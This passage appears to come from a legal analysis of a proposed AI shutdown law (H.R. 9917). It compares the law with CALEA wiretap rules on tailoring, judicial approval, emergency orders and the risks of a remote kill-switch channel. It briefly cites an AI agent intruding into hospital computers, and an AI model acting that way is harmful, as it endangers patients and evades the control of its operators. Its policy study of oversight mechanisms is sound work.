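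| A tap must exclude other customers' communications | The developer must be able to isolate the account, agent or function that causes the harm | Directly reduces the lawful speech that an order stops |
| A court can enforce CALEA only if police have no reasonable alternative | The Secretary must show that a narrower measure would not work | Makes the government prove what intermediate scrutiny would ask anyway |
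| A wiretap order lasts at most 30 days | A shutdown order ends after a few days unless a judge renews it | Stops an order from outlasting the danger |
| A carrier's employee must activate the tap | The developer's staff check the order and carry it out | Reduces the risk that a false order silences millions of users |
| Police may not require a specific design | Homeland Security may set results but not designs | Weakens a compelled-code claim but does little for tailoring |

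Isolation would probably help the government most. In the first Heron order, the fourth question depended on whether the developer could tell the agent's requests apart from everyone else's. If the law had already required the developer to build that ability, a complete stop would seldom be necessary, and the government could defend one when it was necessary. The bill only tells the Secretary to consider requiring narrower measures of this kind. Isolation would also cost more to build than an off switch, so the developers who gain most from it in court might oppose it in Congress.

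Prior approval by a judge matters most for orders that depend on what people say. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must promptly go to court and prove its case. The Court later decided that content-neutral permit rules don't need these procedures. The order against the intruding agent therefore probably doesn't need a judge's approval, although approval would make it easier to defend. The order against the 9,000 users would need a judge's approval and, because it is content-based, would also have to pass strict scrutiny.

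The obvious drawback of requiring a judge's approval first is delay, since an agent that is entering hospital computers may do most of its damage while the judge reads the papers. Wiretap law and California's rule on cutting off communications both let officials act first in an emergency and go to a judge soon afterwards, and a shutdown law could do the same. Either model would add little delay in a real emergency, so the government would have difficulty justifying a law that followed neither.

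### A switch that officials could operate remotely

CALEA does not let the FBI remotely turn on a wiretap at a carrier's switch. H.R. 9917 has no similar rule, so Homeland Security could require developers to install a channel that lets officials stop a model themselves.

CyberScoop argues that the whole bill amounts to a backdoor, and compares it with the Clipper Chip, the government's 1993 encryption device, in which researchers found a serious flaw a year later. The comparison is unfair to the duty to build, because a developer that hosts a model can already switch it off, and requiring it to keep that ability creates no new way in. CyberScoop also acknowledges that the Clipper Chip put the secrecy of messages at risk, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. An intruder can copy calls unnoticed for months, but 30 million Heron users would notice an outage within minutes,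 and the developer could usually restore the service.

CALEA is a much stronger precedent for arguing against a remote shutdown channel. Past attacks suggest that intruders look for this kind of function. In Greece, they turned on interception software that the carrier was not using, and the Salt Typhoon hackers copied information about court-ordered surveillance from American companies. In testimony quoted in *Arguing Against CALEA* (Schneier, 2025), Matt Blaze attributed part of the danger to the fact that networks had changed radically while CALEA's requirements had hardly changed. AI systems are changing at least as quickly. A false shutdown signal sent during a bank's working day, or to a model that helps run a water system, could do serious harm before anyone restored the service.

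The security problem would also weaken the government's case under the First Amendment. Anyone who obtained an official's credentials could shut off a model for all its users, so a remote switch would put far more lawful speech at risk than a switch that only the developer's staff can operate. The government would have to show that it needed the extra speed of a remote switch. In June, a letter that arrived on a Friday evening was enough to make Anthropic take two models offline worldwide within hours, without officials needing access to its servers.
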